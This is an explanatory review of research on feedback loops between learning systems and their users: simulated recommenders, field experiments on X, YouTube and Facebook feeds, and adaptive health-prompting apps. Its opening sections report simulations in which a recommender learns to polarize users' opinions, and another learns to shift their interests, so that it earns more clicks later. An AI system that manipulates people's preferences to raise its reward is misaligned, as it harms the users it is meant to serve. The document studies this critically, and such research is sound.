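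Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site, where a small neural network predicts what each visitor will click and decides which type of article goes on top. Showing a topic raises the visitor's interest in it, and visitors who dislike the top article become less likely to return. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 recommenders, and 20 matching trials without it. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. One type of user usually made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

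More accurate recommenders might cause more change regardless of training method, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more change than the basic method above 60 percent accuracy, but less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. If so, finding no sign of the problem in a weak recommender is little evidence that a stronger successor will avoid it.

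They tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own investments. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site. Other researchers have tried penalizing the shifts directly.

### A recommender that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender deliberately given a long horizon. They call tampering learnable if a recommendation can change a user's opinions in a way that raises the system's later reward. The system exploits tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This test is narrower than comparing how the user changed with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing,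 because a feed that polarizes people by accident influences them without exploiting tampering.

In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. It can't observe the user's opinions, only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. The five simulated users differ in their click probabilities. For example, the "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources.

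Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule for how opinions change. When a left-wing or right-wing user gets an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking articles from their own side goes up, to a maximum of 75 percent. The rule simplifies a finding from social media studies that seeing a lot of content from the other side can increase polarization.

They trained a Q-learning recommender and ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often than before. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist, whom the rule did not affect, got content that matched their initial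 preferences. The same three phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. If that raises the user's click probability from 0.40 to the maximum of 0.75, the last 15 articles gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 expected clicks. The arithmetic works as it did for Bob, except that the learner wasn't given the numbers and had to infer the effect from clicks.

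Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards without, in their view, exploiting tampering. This adds to their concern, because training still kept arriving at the polarizing policy. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the alternative also polarizes its users a little and benefits from it, as about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side.

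### From simulated users to real ones

In both simulations, the researchers programmed the users to change. Krueger and colleagues write that the shift happens "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves. The results are therefore evidence about learning algorithms, not evidence that recommendations change real people. They show that if users can change in a profitable direction, common training methods can find and exploit this without being programmed to. Simulations are well suited to showing this because a researcher can change only the training method and rerun the same random events, which is impossible with real users.

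It is less clear whether a full-sized recommender would find such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. They avoided the deep-learning version that companies would be more likely to use, since it might have settled on a safe policy even if a tampering one scored higher. Their experiment therefore shows the best policy for a small simulation with three sources and 30 steps. A commercial feed chooses among far more items, and it would have to detect that something it showed in March raised clicks in April, while friends, jobs and other apps were also changing what users wanted. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for simulations with more sources, longer sessions and users who change for outside reasons.

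Later work has not closed this gap. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built on their simulation by explicitly rewarding recommenders for manipulating users. Sparr said the thesis was not meant to prove that such tampering was happening, or even that it was possible with the methods of the time. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether deployed recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

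Whether a feed gains by changing what a user wants depends heavily on the size of the effect on real people. In the example with Alice and the celebrity gossip, the feed gave up 40 clicks to gain 0.05 clicks per item, and made up the loss after 800 items. If the gain were 0.001 clicks per item, making up the loss would take 40,000 items, or more than two years at fifty items a day. The feed would also have to detect that tiny gain first.

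## What studies of recommendation feeds show

Studies of real users on Twitter (now X), YouTube, Facebook and Instagram provide evidence on three claims that people often treat as one. The claims are that feeds respond to what users do even when this conflicts with what they wish for, that feeds narrow what users see, and that feeds change what users want or believe. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a feed could keep Alice scrolling for an hour longer than she likes without narrowing what she sees or changing what she wants or believes.

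### How a feed ranks posts and learns from the results

A feed starts with a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to respond in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that Twitter's model in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In a typical design, the feed multiplies each predicted probability $p$ by a weight $w$ and ranks posts by the total:

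$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_{10}\, p_{10}$$

The weights a feed gives to predicted likes and replies can decide which post comes first. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose Alice has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 percent chance of liking a politician's insult and a 1 percent chance of replying angrily. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the insult scores 0.29, so Alice sees the insult first.

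Engineers later retrain the model on records of what users did, which include Alice's responses only to the posts the feed showed her. If an early version wrongly predicted that she dislikes gardening and stopped showing her posts about it, her history contains no gardening clicks, and the next version has little data to correct that prediction.

### Do feeds serve use over wishes?

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

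Overall, participants rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political picks 0.18 SD lower than the chronological list's political tweets. The algorithm's political picks were also much angrier, by 0.75 SD. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. This greater use was consistent with participants' stated preferences for the feed as a whole, but not for political tweets.

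The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's picks. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool was small and the algorithm had chosen about half of it for engagement, so a platform ranking millions of posts by stated preference might get a different result. For example, it might find civil posts from the other side, which were probably rare in this pool.

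In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set weights on basic human values, then ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. These feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are better off when recommendations follow the preferences they would like to have. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, they asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. An ideal preference is one that a person would like to have, so it is a kind of meta-preference. The researchers trained models to predict both kinds of preference, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by predicted actual preference,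 by predicted ideal preference, or at random. The results below are for the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models would have recommended different articles, so they show the effect of choosing one target over the other. All rows except the first use a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
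| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that chose between the models by counting clicks would pick the one that left people feeling worse off. But people also enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, which is a drawback if enjoyment matters at all. The word "ideally" may also have prompted people to give respectable answers. The ideal-preference model ranked personal finance tips above a celebrity paternity scandal, and someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also think they ought to feel better off afterwards. The experiment involved one article per person, so it can't show whether people would stay with such a feed for a year.

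Epstein and colleagues examined whether the loop itself contributes to the gap. In the fall of 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, asked about their values, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts users followed tended to post things that matched the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). The values the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The negative correlation was clear for Democrats, at −0.23, but the correlation for Republicans was close to zero.

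Their explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with, but sometimes reply to what they can't stand. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of strong interest, it shows the user more of the same, and the user replies again. The algorithm would then be misreading the user's interests rather than changing them. The evidence for this loop is thin, though. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8 percent) were replies. They write that future work must test the mechanism causally.

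X's own experience fits the explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait, 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said X then boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

People also have wishes about how long they use an app, not only about what it shows them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020. Some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their future use of phone apps. The tool cut use of the apps in the study by about 16 percent, which suggests that some participants had been using them more than they wished. In a later brief on the experiment, the Hamilton Project (2026) attributes about one third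 of social media use to digital addiction.

People gave something up to act on their wish to use the apps less, which is strong evidence of a gap between how much they use them and how much they want to. The experiment doesn't show that ranking causes this gap, because it compared more and less use of whole apps, including web browsers. People may also overuse an app with a chronological feed.

Americans say they prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, but the heaviest users favor algorithms by 44 to 38 percent. A poll can't establish whether these users are on social media so much because the algorithm suits them or whether they have got used to it.

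### Does the loop narrow what people see?

Narrowing can mean that one person's viewing becomes less varied, or that different people's viewing becomes more alike. A feed could make Alice watch only gardening videos and Bob watch only chess videos, which would narrow what each of them watches while making their viewing less alike.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated how users become more alike. Algorithmic confounding is their term for training a recommender on behavior that its earlier recommendations influenced. At each step, every simulated user picks one item from a list, knowing only roughly how much they will enjoy it and paying more attention to items near the top. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation toolkit, explains that the main comparison is between a recommender that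 trains once and one that retrains repeatedly on users' choices.

In a simulation, repeatedly training the recommendation system made users' choices more similar than they would have been with recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes, without a corresponding gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. The simulation kept users' underlying tastes fixed, so the growing similarity came from what the system showed them.

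In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) also allow users' interests to change in their model. They distinguish the filter bubble, the limited selection that the system shows, from the echo chamber, the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest. They identify conditions under which interests move toward extremes.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice clicks on a gardening video with probability $p$. Each click raises her interest in gardening by $\delta$, and each video she ignores lowers it by $\delta$. On average, one more video changes her interest by

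$$p\,\delta - (1-p)\,\delta = (2p-1)\,\delta$$

If $p$ is above one half, Alice's interest tends to grow, which raises $p$ and makes her interest grow faster. If $p$ is below one half, her interest tends to fade. A slight liking can therefore become a fixation, and a slight dislike can become complete indifference. Showing some items at random and choosing from a large pool both slow the process. Real people also get bored. If Alice's tenth gardening video of the evening lowers her interest whether or not she clicks, the loop may stabilize on its own.

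Field evidence supports only part of this picture. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment on Spotify in which David Holtz and colleagues gave some users personalized podcast recommendations and others a list of podcasts popular with people like them. Personalization increased podcast streams by about 29 percent. It made each person's podcast listening about 12 percent less varied, but it also made users less alike, increasing variety across all users by about 6 percent. This doesn't refute Chaney and colleagues, because the experiment compared personalization with a popularity list, which already steers everyone toward the same shows, rather than with perfect recommendations.

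Whether X's algorithm narrows a feed depends on which categories one counts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Among the political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3 percent were conservative in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological feed, so by this measure the algorithm did not narrow their political content. But it also cut posts from news organizations from 27 to 11 percent of the feed and raised entertainment from 42 to 52 percent.

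*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar political result using AI agents as simulated X users. The algorithm showed left-leaning users over 22 percent more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did, and right-leaning users 17 percent less left-leaning content. This looks like a general rightward tilt in the algorithm rather than a feed narrowing around each user's own politics.

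Feeds also don't necessarily fill up with a user's new interest. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged many of them to follow particular creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Participants engaged more with those creators, but the political makeup of the other content they consumed did not change significantly.

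The loop can also broaden what people see. In a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users, researchers nudged the algorithm toward verified and politically balanced news channels, and the news that people watched became more diverse over time. Nudging the users directly had no effect. A feed based on what people say they want may be narrower than one based on what they click. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents than Twitter's own timeline did.

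### Do feeds change what people want or believe?

YouTube once had a reputation for leading people step by step toward extreme videos. To test this, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) approximated this with bots using more than 150 Google accounts. Each bot first watched videos from a real person's history so that YouTube would learn that person's tastes. Some bots then continued with the videos that person had watched next, while others followed recommendations according to a fixed rule.

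On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had chosen. The difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube, at the time of the study, pushed typical users toward extremes. But bots have no opinions for recommendations to change, and a person may pick the most partisan of ten recommended videos when a bot following a rule would not.

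Four experiments with just under 9,000 people directly tested how video recommendations affect opinions. Participants chose videos on a YouTube-like site, where the researchers manipulated the recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes". This had limited effects on participants' opinions. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users.

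Experiments on real platforms have also often found little effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. The researchers measured these outcomes between two weeks and three months after the change.

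*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same election. The experiment lasted several months and reduced what people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), exposure fell by about 70 percent in the targeted feeds, but none of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and trust in media, changed on either platform.

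Most users had seen little of this material before the experiment, so removing a large share of it took little out of their feeds. Estimates for the heaviest consumers also showed no effect, but were less precise. According to the commentary, a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, and those partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Misleading sources that they missed would have stayed in everyone's feed.

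These results suggest that removing an algorithm, or some of what it shows, changes little in the short run. Gauthier and colleagues found that introducing one can have a different effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24 percent of participants had used the chronological feed before the study, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

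Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, switching to the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

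The difference probably arose because the algorithm had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. An experiment that switches off the algorithm for long-standing users may therefore miss effects it had on them years earlier.

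This is the best field evidence so far that a feed can change people's views and that their own choices can then sustain the change. It has two main weaknesses. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might explain part of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. And since X promoted conservative content to Democrats and Republicans alike, the shift came at least partly from a tilt that all users shared, rather than from a loop that adapted to each of them. The researchers measured a preference shift (or a change of belief), but they didn't ask whether participants endorsed their new views, so whether it is also drift remains open.

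Short experiments can detect changes in feelings toward political opponents when they target the relevant posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Ten days of this changed feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users and also found a reduction in polarization. Because the researchers chose what to change in both studies, the results show that ranking can affect feelings, but not that a feed left to maximize clicks will learn to affect them this way, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender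 did.

The clearest evidence that people's wants change is about their desire to use social media at all. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to cut their use for a few weeks. Use fell by about 39 percent during the payments and stayed lower after they stopped. So using an app now makes people use it more later, which participants seemed to largely ignore when deciding how much to use it. The effect is a habit rather than a change in taste for one kind of content, and it may not depend on personalization.

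### Weeks and years

Suppose a feed shifts its users' views by 0.002 SD a week. After seven weeks the total is 0.014 SD, which is too small for an experiment like that of Gauthier and colleagues to detect. If the weekly shifts simply add up, they reach about half an SD after five years, a large change. But if a tenth of the accumulated shift fades every week, as people talk to friends, forget what they read and follow events, the total never exceeds 0.02 SD. At seven weeks, the two cases differ by about 0.004 SD, and no existing field experiment could tell them apart.

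Feeds may also affect people in the long term by changing what others post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write angrier ones. An experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds would miss this effect, because people in the chronological group would see the angrier posts too.

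These points explain how a large effect could exist without showing up in the data, but they aren't evidence of harm. Someone could use the same reasoning to defend a claim that feeds slowly make people wiser. The claim that the weekly shifts add up needs evidence, such as follow-up surveys showing that a shift grows with years of exposure and doesn't fade after the first few months.

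## Health apps that learn when and how to prompt each user

Unlike a feed, a health app usually starts from a goal that its user has accepted, such as walking more or taking medicine on time. The app has to learn when a message will help with that goal and when it will only annoy the user. Health apps are also easier to study than feeds, because researchers often run the app themselves and can randomize individual messages.

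Many of these apps follow a design called the just-in-time adaptive intervention. At set moments, called decision points, the app checks the user's context, chooses whether to send a prompt and which one, and then records a near-term result, such as steps in the next half hour. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes one such app for people who want to quit smoking. Every two hours, the app uses the person's reported stress to decide whether to suggest a low-effort coping strategy, a more demanding one, or nothing. The near-term result is whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour. The long-term goal is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

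If the app learned only from the long-term goal, it would get one data point per person every twelve weeks. Instead, it learns from what happens in the next hour, which works only if those near-term results lead toward the goal.

### Randomizing every prompt

Klasnja and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Micro-randomized trials* that theories of behavior rarely specify exactly when to send a message. They proposed a trial in which the app randomly sends or withholds a message at every decision point. With five decision points a day, a participant is randomized up to 210 times in six weeks. Researchers can compare the half hours after a prompt with the half hours after no prompt, separately for the first week and the sixth. A trial that gives the app to half the participants and compares the two groups' steps at the end can't show whether the prompts stopped working in week two.

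In the first trial of HeartSteps, a research app that suggests short walks, 44 adults took part for six weeks. On average, a walking suggestion raised steps in the next 30 minutes by 24 percent, or 59 steps. At the start, it raised them by 107 percent, or 271 steps, so most of the effect had disappeared by the end. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomized trial with 93 students, also found a possible increase in steps, and this increase shrank over time.

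Randomization shows that the effect shrank but not why. People may have tired of the prompts, or they may have begun walking without them, which would leave less for a prompt to add. Also, because the trial measures only a half-hour window, it counts a gain if Alice takes a walk at three o'clock instead of after dinner, even though her day's total is the same.

### How HeartSteps chooses when to stay silent

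The fading suggests that a prompt has a cost that appears only later. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, built an algorithm that takes this cost into account, for a 90-day trial with people who have mildly high blood pressure. It learns about each participant separately, starting from estimates based on the first trial. For Alice, it would work like this:

1. At each of five times a day that she has chosen, the app checks whether it can send a prompt. If its sensors suggest that she is driving, it sends nothing.
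2. It updates her dosage $X$, a running measure of recent prompts. The app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent her anything since the last decision point. Half of a prompt's contribution is gone in just under three days.
3. It estimates how much a prompt would increase her steps in the next 30 minutes. The estimate depends on her dosage, her location, how much she uses the app, and how much her activity around this hour has varied over the past week.
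4. It estimates $\eta(X)$, the later reward that a prompt would cost at her current dosage.
5. It calculates the probability that the gain now exceeds $\eta(X)$, limits this number to between 0.1 and 0.8, and sends a prompt with that probability.
6. It records the logarithm of her steps over the next 30 minutes, so doubling a short walk counts as much as doubling a long one. Each night it updates its estimates.

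The delayed cost is

$$\eta(X) = \gamma\,[H(X, 0) - H(X, 1)],$$

where $H(X,0)$ is the total reward the app expects from later decision points if it stays silent now, and $H(X,1)$ is the total if it sends a prompt. As before, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\eta$ were always zero, the algorithm would be a bandit that cares only about the next half hour.

The app calculates $H$ with a simplified model of Alice in which prompts affect her future only through the dosage. The model is crude, but learning all the ways a prompt might change her later behavior would take far more data than 90 days provide. That period has only 450 decision points, and her steps vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the app.

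Here is an invented example, in plain steps with no discounting. Suppose a prompt at a good moment adds $100 - 5X$ steps and one at a poor moment adds $60 - 5X$. Alice's dosage, $X$, is 10. She is at her desk in mid-afternoon, which is a poor moment, but the next four decision points will be good ones and the app will send a prompt at each.

| Decision point | Extra steps if the app sends a prompt now | Extra steps if it waits |
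|---|---|---|
| Mid-afternoon | 10.0 | 0 |
| Evening commute | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| After dinner | 45.1 | 49.9 |
| Next morning | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| Next midday | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| Total | 186.2 | 194.8 |

A prompt now would add 10 steps but reduce the combined effect of the next four prompts by 18.6 steps, so the app should wait. A bandit algorithm that counts only steps taken in the next half hour would send the prompt.

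Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users modeled on 37 people from the first trial. It earned more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. The correction for the delayed negative effects of prompts may not explain all of that gain, because the algorithm also used a better method to separate the effect of a prompt from changes in how much a person walks anyway.

In the pilot with real users, the correction was sometimes slow. One participant's response to prompts began to weaken around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer until about July 16. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the app still sent prompts with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high. Even with a perfect estimate, the app would have kept sending prompts, because the lower limit of 0.1 means about one every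 two days for a user who is always available. That limit annoys people who don't respond, but it also lets the app discover when someone has become responsive again.

### Getting used to one message and recovering

A single dosage treats all prompts alike, although someone who is sick of reminders about heart disease may still respond to a suggestion to visit a park. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, gave each type of message its own state, which changes when the app sends that message and recovers when it doesn't. In their model, the state $x_a$ of message type $a$ follows

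$$x_{a,t+1} = A_a x_{a,t} + B_a \pi_{a,t} + K_a,$$

where $\pi_{a,t}$ is 1 if the app sends that message at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The model also keeps the state within fixed bounds. The expected reward depends on the state and on unknown features of the user.

For example, let $x$ be a message's freshness, with $A = 0.8$, $B = -0.1$ and $K = 0.2$. Freshness settles at 1 if the app never sends the message and at 0.5 if it sends the message every day. If the app sends it every second day, freshness settles at about 0.78 at the time of each sending. Suppose one message adds 100 steps when fully fresh and another adds 70. In the long run, sending the stronger message every day adds 50 steps a day, while alternating the two adds about 66. An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each message's effect as fixed and searches for the best one, so it can miss the benefit of mixing in a weaker message.

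Mintz and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows only with the logarithm of time; for existing algorithms, it grows in proportion to time. The proof assumes that the designer knows $A$, $B$ and $K$, and so knows how quickly people tire of a message and recover. In simulations based on data from an earlier activity trial, the algorithm produced about 1,000 more steps a day than competing algorithms. Trials with real people have found much smaller gains from learning algorithms.

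### What the trials found

Researchers have tested learning algorithms that prompt people to take medication or exercise. In the REINFORCE trial, an algorithm chose the wording of daily texts to people with diabetes, and electronic pill bottles recorded whether they took their medicine (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*). The DIAMANTE trial used texts to encourage walking (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). Google's PEARL trial used notifications in the Fitbit app to encourage exercise (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*). *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a larger program of daily nudges in a health app.

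| Trial | Participants and length | Compared with | Result for personalized messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 60 people with type 2 diabetes, 6 months | No messages | Adherence 13.6 percentage points higher after adjustment |
| DIAMANTE | 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, 24 weeks | Random daily texts, or only a weekly question about mood | Daily steps up 19%, against 1.6% with random texts and 3.9% with the weekly question |
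| PEARL | 7,711 Fitbit users, 60 days | No nudges, random nudges, or nudges based on an initial survey | In month 2, gains of 210, 147 and 135 more daily steps, respectively |
| NudgeRank | 84,764 users who received nudges, 12 weeks | No nudges | 6.17% more daily steps |

To show that personalization helps, a trial needs a comparison group that gets similar but unpersonalized messages. REINFORCE and NudgeRank compared their messages only with no messages, so any sensible text might have produced some or all of the benefit. REINFORCE was also small. Average adherence was 74.3 percent with messages and 67.7 percent without. This 6.6-point gap doubled when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted effect ran from 1.7 to 27.1 points.

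DIAMANTE did include a group that received random texts. In the researchers' statistical model, the adaptive group rose 19 percent, from 3,197 daily steps to about 3,803, while the random-text group rose 1.6 percent, from 3,698 to about 3,757. The adaptive group thus started about 500 steps lower, and the two groups ended within 50 steps of each other. The starting difference was not statistically significant, and the adaptive group may really have improved more, but a group that happens to start low may also rise on its own. Among the 105 people who joined online, the rates of improvement did not differ significantly between groups.

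The adaptive group also got more texts, because the algorithm sent no motivational message only 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent under random selection. Some of its advantage may have come from sending more messages rather than better ones. The algorithm was designed to maximize steps over the next day, so its objective did not include the later burden that HeartSteps tries to estimate.

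PEARL is the best test of personalization because of its size and its comparison groups. In the first month, people who got the algorithm's nudges walked 218 more steps a day than people who got random nudges, relative to where each group had started. In the second month, the difference was 147 steps and no longer statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the algorithm's nudges and survey-based ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not meet its primary endpoint, which included these second-month comparisons, and that the effects may not last long.

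The drop from the first month to the second could be chance, since a separate model of the daily trend found no significant fading of the algorithm's advantage over no nudges. But the analysis left out people who lacked enough days of step data in either month, so anyone who got fed up and stopped wearing the Fitbit early on would not appear in the results. This makes PEARL a weak test of prompt fatigue. Its algorithm also had to send one nudge every day, so it could not learn to skip a day.

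Language models now let a coaching app write its own messages instead of choosing from a list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of one such app, Flourish, with 486 American students. Its chatbot adapts to a student's mood and goals and suggests activities such as journaling or paying someone a compliment. By week six, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive emotion than students on a waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Because no group used a different app, the results don't show how much the personalized coaching contributed.

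### When the measure and the goal separate

When a user sets a goal in advance, a health app has a stated preference to work from, which a feed usually lacks. By asking for help with walking and choosing the hours for her prompts, Alice states how the app may influence her. If she ignores a prompt on a rainy evening, the app can treat this as information about timing rather than as a sign that she has stopped caring about exercise.

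But the app still learns from a proxy. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the reward in HeartSteps may depend on steps, on how people feel about exercise, or on their engagement with the app. If designers choose engagement, the app has the same objective as a feed. Cachia and colleagues found that students used Flourish about 3.5 days a week, above the required two, and took this as a sign of its "intrinsic appeal". But Flourish also awards badges and streaks, so some students may have opened it to maintain a streak.

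Step counts are more closely tied to health, but they can also mislead. An app that counts only steps will learn to prompt Alice to walk even if swimming would be easier on her knees. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes a health insurer's program in which personalized step targets with a bonus helped people meet their weekly goals more often but did not detectably increase their steps over six weeks. A company that judged the program by goals met would consider it a success, even though people may have met more goals because the new targets were easier for some of them to reach.

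Users' initial survey answers can also be a poor guide. In PEARL, one group received nudges based on a survey about what kept them from exercising, but they did no better than people who received random nudges. Many of their nudges were about opportunities to exercise nearby. Users rated this kind worst, and their comments suggest that following them often required sidewalks or stairs that weren't there. The algorithm corrected some of this, but it relied mostly on users' behavior and gave little weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

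A user's goals can change. After an injury, Alice may need a month of rest, but an app whose reward is steps will count each day of rest as a failure. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that fixed goals can discourage people and even reduce their activity. The app in that study adapted the daily target to each person. Such an app can make a target easier to reach, but step counts don't show whether Alice still wants walking to be her main form of exercise.

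None of the trials in the table measured drift. Their main outcomes were steps and adherence, not whether users would endorse the goal and the app's methods after months of prompts. PEARL came closest with an exit survey, in which 78 percent of the algorithm's group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family starting on fitness. But only about 28 percent of participants completed the survey, and 49 percent of respondents who had received no nudges also said they would recommend them. The trials' main outcomes also don't reveal obsessive tracking, because someone who paces the kitchen at midnight to reach a target looks like a success in the step data.

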